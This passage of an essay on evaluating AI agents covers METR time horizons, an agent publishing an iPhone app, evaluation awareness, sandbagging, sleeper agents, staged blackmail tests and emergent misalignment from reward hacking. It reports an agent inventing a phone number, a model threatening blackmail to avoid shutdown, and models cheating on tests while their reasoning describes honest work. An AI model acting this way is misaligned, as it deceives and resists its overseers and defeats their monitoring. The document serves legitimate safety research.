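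Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms. The formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). The model's chance of completing a 15-minute task is 60/75, or 80%, and its chance of completing a four-hour task is 60/300, or 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to this example, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A model with the same 60-minute horizon but a slope of 2 would complete 94% of 15-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour ones.

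An agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs to know which group the task falls in, and can't learn that from the horizon.

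### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, the best agents were becoming too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure reliably. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks takes many hours of human work, because METR has to time people on them too. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts behind the 2025 paper combined.

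METR published results from a harder set of tasks on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. The update focuses on abilities that matter for AI research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

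Models did less well on tasks that depend on judgement. In one of the new tasks, METR asked them to design AI evaluations for its researchers to score. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

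Two further results suggest that a 27-hour horizon is a poor guide to ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Faisal also describes how the writer Ramez Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate the 80% horizon on real workplace tasks, which he put at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

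These weak spots complicate the claim that evaluations need agents. Scoring a philosophical argument takes reading and reasoning, so a model never trained to act could also be tested on it. The five tasks METR (2026) used to examine Opus 5.5 before release included a set of conceptual arguments and a contest in training a small language model quickly. Agents are essential for the training contest but probably not for the conceptual arguments. Evaluators currently have the most trouble with judgement. It is hard to measure mainly because people have to decide what a good answer is, and more capable agents do not remove that difficulty.

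### What a forecast would have missed

Testing real agents shows how fast their ability to act is growing, which forecasters underestimated. Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that agents' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would double about 2.9 times in the twenty months to November 2026 and reach a little over seven hours, but METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

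The uncertainty that Kwa and colleagues reported does not account for the gap. Their 95% interval for the doubling time was 171 to 249 days, which gives forecasts between about five and a half and twelve hours. They also noticed that models released in 2024 followed a faster trend, with a doubling time of 104 days, but thought one year of data was too little to rely on. Extending that trend gives nearly 60 hours, so a reader of the paper in March 2025 could have defended a forecast of seven hours or of sixty. Testing later agents narrowed the range.

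Forecasters who worked closely with these numbers were also surprised. In January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the next model reached about twelve hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative, but warned that the new model's true horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

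The comparison between seven hours and 27 is rough because METR measured them on different tasks. Changing the mix of tasks changes the result, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it released an intermediate version of the test in January. In that version, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from one hour in March 2025, they would have reached about 47 hours rather than 27, so either growth was slower at first or the new tasks give lower readings than the old ones would have.

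Another problem is that the same proportional increase in human time can add more or less difficulty for an AI system, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the two-to-thirty-minute range before March 2025. If anything, that made the old trend look too fast, so this problem cannot explain why the forecast was too low.

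In a second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), every variation of the method changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 leaves nearly twelve hours, still well above seven. The claim that agents improved faster than the seven-month trend therefore looks secure, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

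Like Barnes's early trial, this is better evidence that testers need agents than that any particular developer should train them. METR trained none of these models, and it measured most of them after their release. The forecast was also wrong about something developers were themselves causing. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Agentic training gives models practice at several of these. If every frontier developer had withheld that training in 2025, the 27-hour agent that the forecast failed to predict might not have existed.

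### Publishing an app

METR's tasks are less messy than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points.

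*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a different kind of test, in which agents attempt long, messy, real-world tasks and people assess them by reading closely what the agent did. It argues that ordinary benchmarks, meaning standard sets of automatically scored tasks, can exaggerate ability because developers can train on very similar tasks. They can also understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as being blocked by a test designed to keep out bots.

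For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple to test whether the agent could handle everything besides the programming, including certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review that could last for days. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own virtual computer and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service.

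The agent built a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without being told to save money, the agent handed the checks to smaller helper agents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

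People intervened five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was due to the agent, which could no longer find login details it had received earlier. It asked for help, then found another way in. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent didn't ask for help and entered a made-up number from a range reserved for fictional use. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this later in the logs. They suspect their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help against it.

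A model that only answers questions could have written the code and probably the privacy policy, but it could not have taken this test because it could not have submitted anything to Apple. The agent lost the login details and invented a phone number while keeping track of a job over days and deciding when to involve a person. The results also had a practical use. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple, four weeks before announcing them, that it might soon face large numbers of submissions from agents.

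They acknowledge the method's weaknesses. One run shows that an agent can do something, but not how often it would. Other researchers cannot repeat the run exactly because the App Store and the internet keep changing. They also cannot use such trials to rank models. The published app had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was weak evidence of quality. Open-world evaluations are good for early warning that a task has become possible, but estimating how reliably agents can do it still requires something like METR's repeated trials.

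### When a model recognises the test

Testers also face evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

How much it matters that an agent recognises a test depends on what the test is for. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it recognises the test. Recognition matters more in a test of good conduct, because a model may behave well only when it expects someone to be watching. Failing a test of ability can also mislead, if the model could have succeeded but held back.

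Real agents are therefore most informative when they succeed at something difficult or openly misbehave, and least informative when they behave perfectly. This weakens the preparedness case where it most needs support, because a developer deciding whether to release an agent would like to rely on its good behaviour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues raised the same problem in their 2024 proposal for a ban. Building more agents to test gives more chances to catch bad behaviour, but it does not make a test that finds none much more convincing.

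### The argument from inability

If good behaviour in tests proves little, a developer can try to show that its model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Safety case specialists call this an inability argument. The developer names a harm and works out what abilities a system would need to cause it. Testers then elicit the model's abilities as fully as they can and check that they fall well short of that level.

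Much of the current confidence in frontier models depends on this kind of reasoning. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

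Limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence. If an agent needed a time horizon ten times as long as today's to do a particular harm, that margin would last about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months, and almost two years at the older rate of one every seven months. The real threshold is unlikely to be a single number of hours, but the faster doubling shortens any such margin, and each new model needs a new argument that its capability is still too limited to do the harm.

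For accidents inside its own data centre, a developer that had never trained agents could probably make the argument more easily than one that had. The risk there depends on what the model can do as it stands, and a model without practice at long tasks should have a shorter horizon and a wider margin. The margin would still shrink as the model's reasoning improved, though presumably more slowly. The developer could add that it had given the model no tools.

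The answer changes if other people can get hold of the model. A thief, or a customer with permission to retrain it, could add agentic training, and the developer would then have to show that the retrained model would be harmless too. The experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* suggest that the first steps may be easy, so a careful tester would have to try this training as well. The developer would therefore build an agent, although a temporary one in a closed laboratory, with much less training than a commercial product receives.

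Such a test would give only a lower limit on how capable the model could become. A well-funded thief might train it for months, and the developer would have no experience of its own from which to estimate how much the model would improve. METR measured part of this potential improvement in a 2024 experiment on post-training.

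## What can be learned from models never trained to act

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that roughly tested how much agent ability a developer's post-training adds. It ran three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. One had only been pretrained, while the other two, released in March and June 2023, also had OpenAI's post-training. METR then built better scaffolds around the June version.

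The agents attempted 195 tasks, including building a small web service to a specification, repairing a faulty server, keeping a program running while a second program tried to shut it down, and estimating a quantity without internet access. Raw GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the June version of GPT-4 succeeded 30% of the time. That gain was about as large as the one METR got from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. This scaffold gave the model more tools and had it propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, then picked one. The scaffold raised the June version's score to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

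An evaluator with only the raw model and the simple scaffold would have seen about a sixth of the ability of the model OpenAI had already released. But the experiment only approximates withholding agentic training, because OpenAI's post-training also taught GPT-4 to follow instructions, and a developer that withheld agentic training would still teach that. METR also spent only a day or two improving the raw model's prompt, and it thinks more work would have narrowed the gap.

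Much of the test also had little to do with acting. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the score, and a third of that weight went to GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four possible answers each. If METR kept the four-answer format, guessing blindly on GPQA alone would have earned an overall score of 5%. The raw model's result probably reflects its failure to follow the procedure more than what it knew.

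### The same model before and after agentic training

A better test would start with a model that already follows instructions, measure it as an agent, give it agentic training and measure it again. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *SWE-Master*. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for writing code, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass all the project's tests.

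Without agentic training, the model solved 6.2%. Song and colleagues then collected trajectories from two existing agents, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, and selected about 12,600 successful ones for the model to imitate. Its score rose to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the tests, brought it to 61.4%.

The 6.2% was measured in a different scaffold, OpenHands, so the change of scaffold may explain part of the improvement. It cannot explain most of it, because two other teams had trained the same model on demonstrations, and their versions, SWE-Gym-32B and Skywork-SWE-32B, scored 20.6% and 38.0% in OpenHands.

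The gap between these results shows that a quick test can underestimate what a model could be trained to do. An evaluator who used the SWE-Gym paper's method when it appeared in December 2024 would have concluded that the model might be trained to solve a fifth of the problems. Fourteen months later, with better demonstrations, more training and a different scaffold, the same model solved three-fifths.

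Most other recent studies start with a model that is already an agent, so they measure what further agentic training adds. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding agent, on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of required checks that the agent's work passed, and it fell to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, including two that used scaffolds not used in training. On SWE-Marathon, where experts might need up to 400 hours for a task, the agent completed five tasks in 20, up from one. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in the result.

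Mehta and colleagues also examined what the extra training had changed. Before it, the median failed attempt on one benchmark, DeepSWE, already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the agent built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, and so failed 16 of 137 tests. After training, it put them in the right place and passed all 137. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge and learned "a way of finishing work". Someone reading the earlier attempts could have seen most of what the model knew, but would have had trouble predicting how often it would finish a job.

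Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company behind the code editor trained an older model in the same family, Kimi K2.5. The company pretrained it further on code, then used reinforcement learning inside the product's own scaffold. The score on Cursor's private benchmark rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. On a public benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the new model scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% that Kimi K2.5's developer had reported. The training may have helped most on tasks similar to those done in the product. In *SWE-Universe* (2026), agentic reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's score on the same public benchmark from about 32% to 42%.

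| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Song and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | 6.2% | 61.4% | Demonstrations, reinforcement learning and scaffold |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (Mehta and colleagues) | DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | More reinforcement learning for an existing agent |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (Mehta and colleagues) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | More reinforcement learning for an existing agent |
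| Kimi K2.5 (Cursor) | CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | Pretraining on code, then reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (*SWE-Universe*) | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% | Reinforcement learning |

Models can also gain some ability to act without agentic training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes "agentless" reinforcement learning, in which a model repairs software through a fixed sequence of steps instead of choosing its own actions. This training improved the model's results when it later worked as an agent. A developer that withheld agentic training but kept rewarding good code would probably still make its models better agents.

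### Ability and reliability

If agentic training only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, evaluators can avoid the expense of that training by running the model without it many times. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it a search tool and questions that need two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first, such as the nationality of a film's director. The model made 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. It answered 77 correctly at least once. After reinforcement learning on 200 other questions, including some that needed only independent searches, it answered 81 by the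 same measure.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that agentic training can give a model new abilities on tasks whose steps depend on each other. Their evidence is thin. The trained model answered five questions that the untrained model did not, and missed one that the untrained model answered. Two equally good models that differed on six questions would split them at least that unevenly about a fifth of the time by chance. On 100 maths problems without the search tool, each version solved 84, including three that the other did not. The overlap between the models is more useful to evaluators than the difference. The untrained model had already answered 76 of the trained model's 81 questions at least once.

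Repeated attempts help much less on long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will finish about one attempt in 38,000, so 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish more than a third of its attempts. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the difference is smaller in practice, but over a long task a modest gain in reliability can look like a new ability. Evaluators who study only models never trained to act are therefore most likely to be wrong about the long tasks that matter most for autonomy.

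### Bringing out ability without a large training run

Besides repeating a test, evaluators can try to recover an ability that a model has but does not show by training it lightly. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied how well this works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

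Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also restored full performance with one correct demonstration in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, but they warn that models with a password may be unusually easy to unlock.

These experiments are weaker evidence about agency than they seem. A password-locked model has already learned the skill, whereas a model without agentic training may never have learned to recover from a failed payment or keep track of a job for two days. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their method does not measure what a model would gain from tools, scaffolds or a very large training run. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and Woodworth, 2026) looks for hidden behaviour by training only a limited part of the model. The smaller the change that produces a behaviour, the more likely the model already nearly had it.

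In a June 2026 paper, also titled *Position*, Arthur Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe three other sources of improvement, all outside the base model. The first is more computation while the model runs, which in one case they cite let a small Qwen model match OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. The second is the system around the model, including its tools, its scaffold and any fine-tuning for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown security flaw. The third is access to restricted assets, such as a government's classified data.

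Developers cannot test for all of this before release. A scaffold costs little compared with pretraining, and once someone publishes a good design, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that testers estimate what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than its absolute limit. METR's elicitation guidelines similarly aim for what a small, experienced team can achieve within a month. METR warns that the result may still be too low if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as an obvious failure, or too high if testers excuse real failures.

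The size of these gains is hard to predict. The nonprofit SaferAI tried to forecast them by asking how much extra training computation would produce the same improvement, but concluded that the available data were not good enough. In METR's 2024 experiment, two scaffolds popular at the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did worse than METR's very simple one. Scaffolding has stayed important since. The UK AI Security Institute's first report on frontier trends describes it as a key factor in advancing the frontier, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

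Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, since most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the best results still require the best models. Training and scaffolding also depend on each other. Extra computation at run time did little for early models, but reinforcement learning made later ones much better at using it. A scaffold that works very well with a trained agent may therefore do much less for a model without agentic training, and evaluators could mistake the weaker result for a limit on what the model can become.

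### If agency is easy to bring out

Both sides of the dispute therefore face a dilemma. If agency is easy to bring out of a model, evaluators can do so themselves for a test, so they lose little when developers withhold agentic training. But anyone else who gets the model can do the same, so withholding the training protects little. If agency is hard to bring out, withholding the training protects more, but evaluators also lose more.

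The dilemma is strictest when evaluators and outsiders can do the same things to a model. Let T be the score a model would reach with full agentic training, E the best score evaluators can get without that training, and O the best score outsiders can get without it. Withholding the training hides T − E of the model's potential score from evaluators and denies T − O to outsiders. If E and O are equal, society loses as much knowledge as it gains in protection.

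Withholding full training can hide a different amount of capability from evaluators than it keeps from users. Suppose full training would raise a model's score to 60%. Evaluators inside the company can retrain it lightly and reach 40%, while customers can only prompt it and reach 10%. Withholding the training then hides 20 points from evaluators and keeps 50 from customers, which seems worthwhile. But if a thief copies the model and spends a year training it to 55%, withholding keeps only five points from the thief, while evaluators who had a month to retrain it still miss 20.

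Withholding therefore works best when the developer keeps the model secure, does not let customers retrain it, and lets trusted evaluators modify it freely. It works worst for an open-weight model, because outsiders have unlimited time and can use every method published after its release. Supporters of withholding have a strong reason to care about security and to let evaluators build a few agents for testing.

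The evidence so far suggests that turning current models into agents is moderately difficult. With a prompt and a scaffold, they can do a good deal on short tasks. To get reliable work on long tasks, Song and colleagues needed thousands of demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning. That is too much for most hobbyists but well within reach of a company or a government. Mehta and colleagues used 64 graphics processors, and Song and colleagues have published their code.

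If every developer withheld agentic training, evaluators would have no new agents to copy demonstrations from, but they could still use reinforcement learning alone. SA-SWE-32B, another model in Song and colleagues' comparison, received its agentic training only through reinforcement learning and solved 39.4% of the SWE-bench problems.

When the goal is to measure ability, premise 3 is weaker than supporters of the preparedness case tend to assume. Evaluators can learn much of what they need from small, temporary agents if they have ample funding and full access to the model, but not if they have only prompts and a few weeks. To learn how agents behave, however, evaluators also need to know whether a model in a scaffold behaves like a trained agent.

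### Readable steps and end-to-end training

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about this in 2023, in a discussion of Christiano's essay on sharing information about model capabilities. Christiano expected developers to build agents out of many calls to a language model. Each call would do something a person could understand and pass on its result in human-readable form. He guessed that training the whole agent on the outcome of its work would make only a marginal difference to performance. He thought that, at a given level of ability, an agent would be safer if it relied more on its scaffold and less on a large model.

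Habryka expected developers to train models directly in complicated, game-like environments until the models learned to plan over long periods. He thought this was the fastest way to build capable agents, and that the resulting agents would be hard to audit or align.

Habryka was closer to right about method. Mehta and colleagues used a minimal scaffold that offered only a command line, and based the reward on the final state of the work. Cursor trains its agent to summarize its progress when a job gets too long for the model's input, and applies the final reward to those summaries too. In 2023, a scaffold designer would have written the instructions for that step by hand.

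The size of the effect is harder to judge. In Song and colleagues' results, imitation accounted for most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning on outcomes added only 3.6 percentage points. But the model was imitating agents whose developers had probably trained them on outcomes too. Mehta and colleagues used no imitation, and reinforcement learning alone improved an already good agent by between 4.7 and 20 points.

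Christiano was partly right about readability. Mehta and colleagues could follow their agent's reasoning, commands and tests closely enough to work out where an attempt went wrong. Fixed sequences of steps have also performed well. SWE-Swiss-32B repairs software through a set procedure called Agentless and solved 58.0% of the SWE-bench problems, close to the 61.4% solved by Song and colleagues' agent. Its developers gave it special training with reinforcement learning, but its result still shows that software repair, at least, may not need much freedom of action.

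A model in a scaffold and a trained agent can therefore have similar abilities but acquire their habits differently. The scaffolded model mostly imitates what a person with the same goal would write, while the trained agent also repeats whatever earned rewards in training, including behavior its developers did not intend. Cursor noticed during training that its model had begun to write long chains of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the command line. The company added rewards to correct this.

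Early in reinforcement learning, Song and colleagues' agent sometimes kept writing and revising tests without submitting its work. About a fifth of its attempts ran out of time or steps, and about a quarter of those already contained a working repair. The researchers began submitting unfinished work automatically, for half the usual reward. They had also blocked two commands that could have let the agent look up the real solution in the project's history.

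These researchers would have learned little about such habits from a scaffolded model, because the training itself produced them. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger for research on behaviour than for measuring ability. Even a very capable model in a scaffold could be a poor guide to the behaviour of a weaker one trained for months with rewards.

### Simulations, people, theory and other agents

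Another substitute is a simulation of the environment in which an agent acts, which is useful when real actions would be expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo. Song and colleagues used a model, SWE-World, to predict how a repair would do in the real tests without running them. Its predictions were right in roughly three cases out of four. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the agent's score from 61.4% to 70.8%; a perfect choice would have scored 76.2%. But SWE-World replaces the tests, not the agent, and its developers trained it on records of agents' repairs and the real test results.

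People can also play the part of an agent. A security team might ask a colleague to try to copy confidential files and see whether the alarms go off. This is a good way to find gaps in procedures without building anything dangerous. But the team would learn little about the mistakes a model would make, since few people would invent the results of a file search, as the model in Beth Barnes's early trial did. People are also too slow for a team that needs thousands of attempts.

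Theory can show where to expect problems. Mehta and colleagues knew, without first watching it happen, that an agent rewarded for each new requirement it meets might break old features to meet more of them, so they removed the reward for any attempt that did this. Bengio and colleagues' argument that a reward-maximising system has an incentive to remove human control is also theoretical, and if it is correct, waiting for experimental proof would be a mistake. Theory is much worse at predicting how often a problem will occur, or which of many possible problems a particular agent will have. Song and colleagues had to watch their agent to discover that it would not submit its work.

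Small agents are a better source of that kind of detail, and developers already rely on them. Before training its large model, Cursor used a much smaller one to check that more pretraining on code would lead to better results after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also helped both sizes of model that Song and colleagues trained, raising the score of the smaller one, which had about an eighth as many parameters, from 27.6% to 33.4%. Small agents are least useful for studying what happens late in a difficult job, because they rarely get that far. Even Kimi K2.7 Code, a very large model, completed none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 before its extra training, so researchers would have had little to observe about how it behaves near the end of those tasks.

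A single developer's best substitute for training its own agent is probably an open-weight agent trained by someone else. Researchers can inspect it, retrain it and run it as often as they can afford, as Mehta and colleagues did with Kimi K2.7 Code. A competitor would not normally give this much access to a closed model, but the open-weight agent might differ from the developer's own models in important ways. If every developer stopped training models to act, including those that publish their weights, existing open-weight agents would remain available but would gradually become less like the newest models.

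## Deliberately flawed agents as research subjects

Misbehaviour in AI models may be rare or well hidden, so researchers can train or prompt a model to misbehave and study it in a closed laboratory. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Several of the best-known model organisms are not agents, which counts against premise 2 of the preparedness case, the claim that experiments on misbehaviour require agents.

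### Building a failure on purpose

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic set out the method in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). They wrote that researchers had almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most. One was deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training so that people will release it, then pursues a different objective. Another was a kind of reward hacking in which a model behaves well where people watch closely and cheats elsewhere. Without even toy examples of these failures, researchers were choosing their projects largely on philosophical grounds.

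Researchers first build a model that shows one such failure. They then vary the conditions, such as how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour, how much the model knows about its own situation, or how long it can reason before answering. Hubinger and colleagues compare the result to a phase diagram, which shows the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. Finally, they try remedies on the model. Because researchers planted the failure themselves, they can tell whether a remedy removed it and whether a detection method missed it.

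Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise of this last kind. The flawed model exploited biases in the reward models that score a chatbot's answers, and concealed this. Four teams of people investigated it, and methods they developed were later used to inform audits of models in production. The flaw affected the model's answers, so it did not require an agent.

Hubinger and colleagues advised researchers to use the earliest and smallest models that can show a given failure, since those models can do the least harm. By that rule, researchers need a frontier agent only for failures that no weaker model can show.

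### A scale of realism

Model organisms differ in how much the researchers had to help the failure along. Hubinger and colleagues describe four degrees of realism. Take a coding model that tampers with the tests it is supposed to pass:

- **Existence proof.** The model tampers with the tests when researchers train or instruct it to.
- **Special circumstances.** Nobody asks for tampering, but the researchers choose a training set-up that makes it likely, for example by leaving the test files easy to edit.
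- **Ordinary training.** The model learns to tamper during training much like what a developer would use for a real product.
- **Training meant to prevent it.** The developer penalises tampering, and the model learns to tamper only when it would not be caught.

An existence proof shows only that a failure is possible, but a failure that survives training meant to prevent it is evidence that careful developers will encounter it too. Hubinger and colleagues recommend starting with a great deal of help to produce the failure ("spoonfeeding") and gradually removing it. The amount of help still needed is a rough measure of how far away the failure is from occurring without help.

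### Planted deception and staged blackmail

One design in the 2023 proposal tests whether a model can behave well throughout training and change afterwards. Researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them. They label every training conversation as training and reward only replies that look helpful, harmless and honest. The model also has a private scratchpad, which the researchers delete before scoring so that training puts no direct pressure on its contents. Afterwards, they change the label to "deployment" and check whether the hostile replies return.

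*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) became the best-known work in this line. The team trained deceptive behaviour into language models, and it persisted through safety training. A developer that ended up with such a model therefore could not count on safety training to repair it. But the experiment shows only that such persistence is possible, and provides little evidence about whether a model would become deceptive on its own. The experiment needed neither agentic training nor a scaffold.

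Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) staged a situation instead of deliberately giving the model a flaw. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a review of research on such failures, describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 tried to blackmail a supervisor to avoid being shut down. The supervisor and the shutdown were fictional, but the model operated a real computer to send the message.

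Testing whether a model will make such a threat requires only a scaffold. Researchers could give a model without agentic training some emails and a command for sending a reply, then record what it writes. Operating a screen and keyboard takes more training, but that part of the demonstration concerns the model's ability rather than its conduct.

But a scaffold makes the result harder to interpret. A scaffolded model mostly imitates people, so when a story contains a shutdown and a compromising secret, it may produce a threat because a thriller would include one. It may also recognise that such a neat scenario is a test. Researchers could find out whether agentic training makes threats more or less likely by running the scenario on the same model before and after that training, which would require training an agent.

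### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broader misbehavior "emergent misalignment." It can also occur in a model that isn't acting as an agent. ICLR Blogposts describes an earlier experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user began to assert that AI should enslave humans.

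Outside researchers could not repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because they lacked both Claude's weights and the details of its training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Most of the reward came from passing the tests, but the models could cheat in three ways, one of which was to end the program with a success signal before the tests could check anything.

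In one version, the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In another version, the prompt did not mention the cheats, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The misconduct that followed varied by test and by model. Among the models trained on documents alone, the worst was a copy of the smaller Olmo, which gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. Most of that came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague in 65% of cases. On two sets of general questions, its rates were only 2.5% and 5.5%. A control model with the same training but no way to cheat also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so the cheating may not explain the whole increase.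 When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but became less misaligned.

They also found that models trained with a penalty for straying too far from their original behaviour tended to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Anthropic had not reported this. Developers often use such a penalty, and if the same thing happens in commercial training, people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning could miss the cheating.

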